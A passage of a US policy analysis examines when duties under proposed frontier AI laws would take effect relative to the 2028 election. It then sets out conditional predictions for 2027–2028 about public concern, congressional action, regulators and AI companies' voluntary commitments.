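Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the president signed it. The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the next president takes office on 20 January 2029.

| Law signed | Most duties begin | Position in the calendar |
|---|---|---|
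| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2028 | 67 days before the election |
| 7 May 2027 | 7 November 2028 | Election day |
| 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2029 | 55 days after the election, 19 days before the inauguration |
| 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2029 | More than four months into the next presidency |

A law signed in mid-2027 would therefore bind the companies only after voters had chosen a new president. That president could not repeal it alone, but could appoint a regulator who did little. Congress can also cancel recent regulations by a simple majority if the president agrees, as it did in 2017 and 2025, so it could cancel rules that the regulator finished in the last months of 2028.

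Shorter deadlines would change this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the government 180 days to write its main rules. If the count began on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due on 28 December 2027, more than ten months before the election, though agencies often miss such deadlines. AI may also be a bigger issue by the election. A poll for *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards.

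### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

Each prediction below depends on a condition, and each could turn out wrong within two years.

| If | Then | Evidence against it in 2027 or 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI incident seriously harms the public | News coverage of AI's dangers falls well below its level of autumn 2026, but stays above that of 2022 | Coverage stays at the 2026 level for two years, or drops back to the 2022 level |
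| News coverage falls | About half of Americans remain more concerned than excited about AI | Pew's figure drops below 40%, where it was in 2021 and 2022 |
| The parties do not settle their dispute over state laws | Congress passes no broad frontier AI law by the end of 2027 | A law passes while the dispute continues, or Congress overrides a veto |
| A law creates a regulator with its own duties | The regulator keeps working when attention falls | Congress denies it money, or the president leaves it without a head |
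| No law passes | The companies' promises weaken | All six signatories of the Accord still use outside auditors and report the results at the end of 2028 |
| Electricity bills keep rising | Towns keep voting against data centres | The restrictive side loses most local votes in November 2028 |

The prediction about public opinion is the safest, because Pew's figure barely moved from 2023 to 2026 while governments changed their tone twice. The prediction about a law is the least certain, because the outcome depends on a few dozen legislators and on Trump, who has changed course on AI policy more than once in 2026.

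A serious accident would upset several of these predictions at once. Congress could act quickly after the *Exxon Valdez* spill because it already had drafts to debate. There was no comparable draft for frontier AI in 2023, but now there are three. If an accident happened in 2027, Congress could take up one of them within weeks, although it would still have to settle the dispute over state laws.
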